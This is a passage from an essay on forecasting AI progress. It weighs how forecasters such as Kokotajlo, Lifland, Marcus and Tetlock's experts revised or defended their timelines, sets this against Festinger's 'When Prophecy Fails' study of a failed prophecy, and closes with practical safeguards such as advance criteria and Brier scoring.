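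But the public evidence could not distinguish a lasting acceleration from one exceptional model, as Zvi himself acknowledges. The scores of unreleased models made the difference, and outsiders had not seen them. A well-calibrated model should also be surprised by a 4% event about once in every 25 such predictions, so one surprise does not prove that the August forecast was careless. (Zvi attributes the 4% to Kokotajlo, but it came from the model, and his own probability may have been higher.)

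You can check whether the revision went too far by calculating how strong the evidence for it would have to be. In August, Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, so suppose he gave the harder milestone of a superhuman AI researcher 15% by the end of that year. Moving to 55% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 7. If Kokotajlo started at 35%, he would need a ratio of only 2.3 to reach 55%. METR's report could therefore justify Kokotajlo's revision but not Lifland's, unless Lifland also had other evidence. The group said it did have other evidence, though METR's report was the largest single influence.

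Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, had stated in advance how he would revise his forecast. If AI made Anthropic's employees as productive as if they worked four times as fast, his median for an Automated Coder would fall from four years away to about 1.3. He estimated that a gain of that size would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues derived almost exactly that speed-up from METR's study, so by Greenblatt's rule a forecaster who believes the study should shorten their dates sharply. The match is imperfect because Greenblatt reasoned from staff productivity, while METR estimated the pace of progress, which could have other causes.

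Zvi, in *AI #194*, also thought there had been "too much updating", and that only part of it was people catching up. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and said he would be surprised but not shocked if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one had appeared by the end of 2028. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, wanted forecasters to revise in the opposite direction, because AI's performance on real research tasks was falling further behind its test scores. METR's study supports Zvi's position more than Naam's, but a likelihood ratio of 7 is high for a report whose best evidence readers can't see.

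If 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, Zvi expects some people to say that everyone who thought one possible has been discredited. He thinks they should lose some credibility, but only about as much as the election forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016, would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won. Suppose the AI Futures forecasters gave the milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a sceptic gave it 5%, both assuming no slowdown. The odds favouring the forecasters' view over the sceptic's would fall to 42% of their earlier value (0.40/0.95) if the milestone didn't arrive by then, and rise twelvefold if it did.

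## How people have treated evidence against their expectations

The best-known account of what believers do when a predicted date passes is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They studied a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that beings from space were sending her messages. The messages warned of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and promised that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group by posing as believers.

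Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Early on the 21st, Martin announced a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Her followers, who had been turning reporters away, began telephoning them. Festinger and his colleagues concluded that committed believers who have one another's support will keep a belief after events refute it, and will try harder to convert other people. They attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

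### What Festinger's papers contain

*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the group did nearly the opposite. Its members had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a doctor and Martin's most important follower, sent her prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers. The psychologists wrote that apparently none published it, but the magazine *Roundhouse* printed it in September 1954. Three days before the predicted flood, Riecken wrote in his notes that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing". On Christmas Day, an observer saw no recruiting.

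The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected spacemen to pick her up physically. She kept teaching for decades under another name, and in the 24 volumes of her teachings she neither defended the failed prophecy nor repeated the message that replaced it.

Riecken had also influenced what he was there to observe. The group called him Brother Henry and believed he had a special spiritual role. When the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out of the house. He came back saying all his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their observers made up a third of the group.

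Kelly goes a little too far in concluding that every major claim in the book is false. By his own account, members defended the new message for several days. Laughead later suggested that perhaps it was their spirits that had been lifted, which is the kind of reinterpretation the psychologists described. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the failure. Kelly replies that only belief in this particular prophecy counts. The same dispute arises over someone who gives up on 2027 but still expects a singularity. In both cases, whether people kept a belief despite the evidence depends on which belief the evidence was against.

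Studies of other groups mostly support Kelly. Researchers who followed a Pentecostal group in the early 1960s found no surge in recruiting after its prophecy failed, and Jehovah's Witnesses have recruited less after their predictions failed. Groups that survive are also easier to find and study than groups that fall apart. Kelly checked five groups that an influential 1985 review cited as having survived. Two had disintegrated immediately, a third had lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to a fourth.

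None of this refutes the theory of cognitive dissonance itself. *Cognitive dissonance and journalism*, which summarizes a reply by the psychologist Eddie Harmon-Jones, points to thousands of later experiments on it. It adds that Festinger expected belief to intensify only under five conditions and never claimed it would last forever.

### How far the comparison with prophecy holds

Fisher and Severini report that critics have long accused Kurzweil of arguing like a preacher. He has called the Singularity our "destiny" and expects intelligence to eventually fill the universe. When the makers of a documentary asked him whether God exists, he replied, "Not yet." Vinge wrote in 1983 that nobody could yet predict which technical process would bring about the singularity, but that this was not important. A belief that doesn't depend on any particular process can survive the failure of every technical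 forecast, much as a general belief in UFOs survived the failure of Martin's flood prediction.

Festinger's five conditions allow a more careful comparison:

| Condition | Martin's group | People who forecast a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| A deep conviction that affects how people live | Members prepared to leave the Earth | Some have chosen their careers because of it |
| Actions that are hard to undo | Laughead lost his job | Investors have spent enormous sums on data centres |
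| A prediction specific enough to fail | A flood on a stated day | A few give dates and clear tests |
| Undeniable evidence that it failed | No flood | Rare, because AI improves gradually and people disagree about what counts as AGI |
| Support from other believers | They waited together in one house | Many work in the same few organisations |

The third and fourth conditions are usually missing, so even Festinger's theory gives little reason to expect believers to become more fervent when a singularity fails to arrive on time. They are more likely to quietly move the date and forget what they said before. Sceptics can do this too, since they also have reputations and colleagues to think about, and "AI will never really understand" is no easier to refute than "the singularity is coming".

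The comparison also fails because AI forecasts depend partly on things people can measure, such as research productivity, and forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later in response. Nothing anyone could have measured in November 1954 would have changed Martin's date. A person's motives also don't determine whether a forecast is true. The returns to research may be above 1 even if someone believes in an intelligence explosion for much the same reasons that others believe in salvation.

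### Three defences of a failed forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying experts' forecasts in the mid-1980s and collected about 28,000 predictions on politics and economics. According to Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*, the average expert did roughly as well as random guessing, though one group did somewhat better. Tetlock called the better group foxes, because they drew on many ideas, and the others hedgehogs, because they relied on one big idea. The media tend to prefer hedgehogs, according to CXO Advisory's summary of his 2005 book.

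Tetlock also compared the experts' revisions with Bayes' rule, and listed the defences they used when their forecasts failed. Three of them are common in arguments about AI. Each can be reasonable, but Tetlock found that experts who had been wrong used such defences much more readily than those who had been right, even though luck helps forecasts as often as it spoils them.

**"I was only wrong about the timing."** In August 2026, the AI Futures forecasters judged that progress was somewhat slower than in their *AI 2027* scenario. At 80% of the scenario's speed, an event it placed 24 months after publication should happen after 30 months. The defence is fair here because it gives a new date that can also be missed.

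The psychologist Gary Marcus, a sceptic, published an article in March 2022 called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". GPT-4 came out a year later and was much better than its predecessors. In November 2024, after reports that larger models were bringing smaller gains, Marcus said his view had been confirmed. He had a point, since developers were turning to new methods such as training models to reason at length. But he had not said in 2022 how much further progress would prove him wrong.

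**"It nearly happened."** In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this was already true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, which is a much narrower claim. Anthropic's published figure for May 2026 was over 80%. A near miss can still be good evidence. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code in early 2025, so anyone who expected that share to reach only 20% was further off than Amodei.

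Sceptics more often have to explain why something did happen, so they argue that it barely happened or didn't quite happen. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has graded his own dated predictions every January since 2018. When driverless taxis began carrying the public in American cities, he objected that people still helped the cars remotely. This objection is reasonable if the original prediction required cars that never need help. Counting how often people step in, and whether that number falls, would test it.

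**"The conditions weren't met."** In the 2000s, de Grey gave even odds of effective treatments for human ageing within about 25 years if the research received enough money. He has since blamed delays on a lack of funding. This defence is legitimate because he stated the condition in advance, but it would become less convincing if the money arrived and he then asked for more.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Two years later, the program Mac Hack beat him. Dreyfus replied that he had only described the programs of 1965, not predicted what later ones would do. His wording supports him, but later programs can't prove a critic wrong if he never says what they will fail to do.

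### Ninety-five old predictions

Sceptics often dismiss forecasts of AI because AI always seems to be twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), using 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, the earliest from 1950. They found that the most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. They concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed.

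The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the main clue was that their public data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether experts know anything special about AI.

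The cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years ahead doesn't depend on that comparison, but it is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than it seems, because a forecaster's honest median can stay twenty years away as time passes. The sample is also skewed. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. In a survey from the early 1970s, most computer scientists expected human-level AI no earlier than 2014. The survey covered far more people than made individual predictions in that period, yet Armstrong and Sotala counted it as a single prediction.

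### Forecasters who expected too little

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a four-month tournament in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. Participants wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and could win prizes for persuasive explanations. They stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

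In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar reports forecasts of when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, answer questions across many fields, write good code and learn a difficult video game quickly. The median date was 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for AI experts. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would declare by 2030 that AGI existed. Their arguments for late dates included Kurzweil's failed predictions and what they saw as an optimistic bias on Metaculus.

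Some of the experts must also have contradicted themselves in a survey after the tournament. Their median estimate of the chance of a year with more than 15% world economic growth was 16% by 2070 but only 10% by 2100, even though the later deadline includes the earlier one. Debate reduced the spread of dates for the system described above by 38% among superforecasters but increased it by 35% among the AI experts, of whom there were only nine. The superforecasters' closer agreement was not evidence that their dates were accurate.

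Some of the short-range questions have since been settled. In 2025 the Institute reported that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025. That result favours the experts' view over the superforecasters' by a ratio of 3.7, but neither group had thought it likely.

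The Institute surveyed another expert panel in April and May 2026 and published the results as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Combining the experts' two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The Institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

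These forecasters may well have taken the evidence into account. The superforecasters' median moved from 2060 to 2047, even though the newer definition of AGI is more demanding, requiring AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The experts' median stayed at around 2050, but the harder definition may have offset a similar shift.

How much someone should revise a late date for AGI after a missed benchmark forecast depends on why they expected a late date. High scores are only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they expected high scores. Someone who expected AGI to come late because benchmarks would improve slowly has lost the main reason for the forecast. If that person now says that benchmarks never mattered much, they are making a new argument that needs separate evidence.

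*Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates* (2025), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics who spent eight weeks discussing their disagreements. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Both changes were small, possibly because the discussions produced little new evidence about the rest of the century.

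### Frequent small revisions

*Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), by Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, analysed more than 400,000 forecasts from a four-year tournament with almost 500 questions about world events. The most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts, while the least accurate tended either to repeat their first answer or to make rare, large changes.

Good forecasters made small revisions partly because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction, so making smaller revisions won't necessarily make someone else more accurate. The questions also covered months rather than decades, and minor news usually arrived steadily. A single report can still justify a large change if it contains enough new information.

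Small steps can even be a sign of error if they all go in the same direction. Suppose a forecaster raises their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2035 by two points every month for a year, from 30% to 54%. If the forecaster could have predicted the later increases after the first few months, they should have made a larger increase sooner.

### Practical safeguards

Forecasters can make the convenient defences harder to use by writing down in advance what would count for and against their view. Vinge did part of this when he listed the symptoms of a world without a singularity. A better list would also give the probability of each sign if the forecast is right and if its main rival is right. It would name any excuses and set a limit on each. For example, a forecaster might allow for deliberate pauses, but only for as many months as they lasted.

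In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on one of his exams, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on five out of six of his exams by 2029. Two months later GPT-4 got an A on the same exam, and Caplan, who had been sceptical of AI, said he would probably lose the bet. The test was simple and agreed in advance, so he had little room to argue that the result didn't count.

Fixed review dates prevent people from checking their forecasts only when the news is good. Brooks's annual reviews are a useful model, but someone other than the forecaster should do the grading. Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 far higher than Armstrong's volunteers did.

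Timing and direction should also have separate scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Here is how it might have worked for two invented forecasters in March 2025, predicting how much of Anthropic's code Claude would write. The results assume that Claude's share had not reached 90% by September 2025, as Anthropic's later figure suggests:

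| Prediction | Believer's chance | Sceptic's chance | Result | Believer's score | Sceptic's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% by September 2025 | 80% | 10% | No | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| More than half by May 2026 | 90% | 20% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Total | | | | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The believer and the sceptic forecast equally well overall, but they need to correct different mistakes. The believer should expect the next milestone to take longer, and the sceptic should reconsider how much AI will eventually be able to do.
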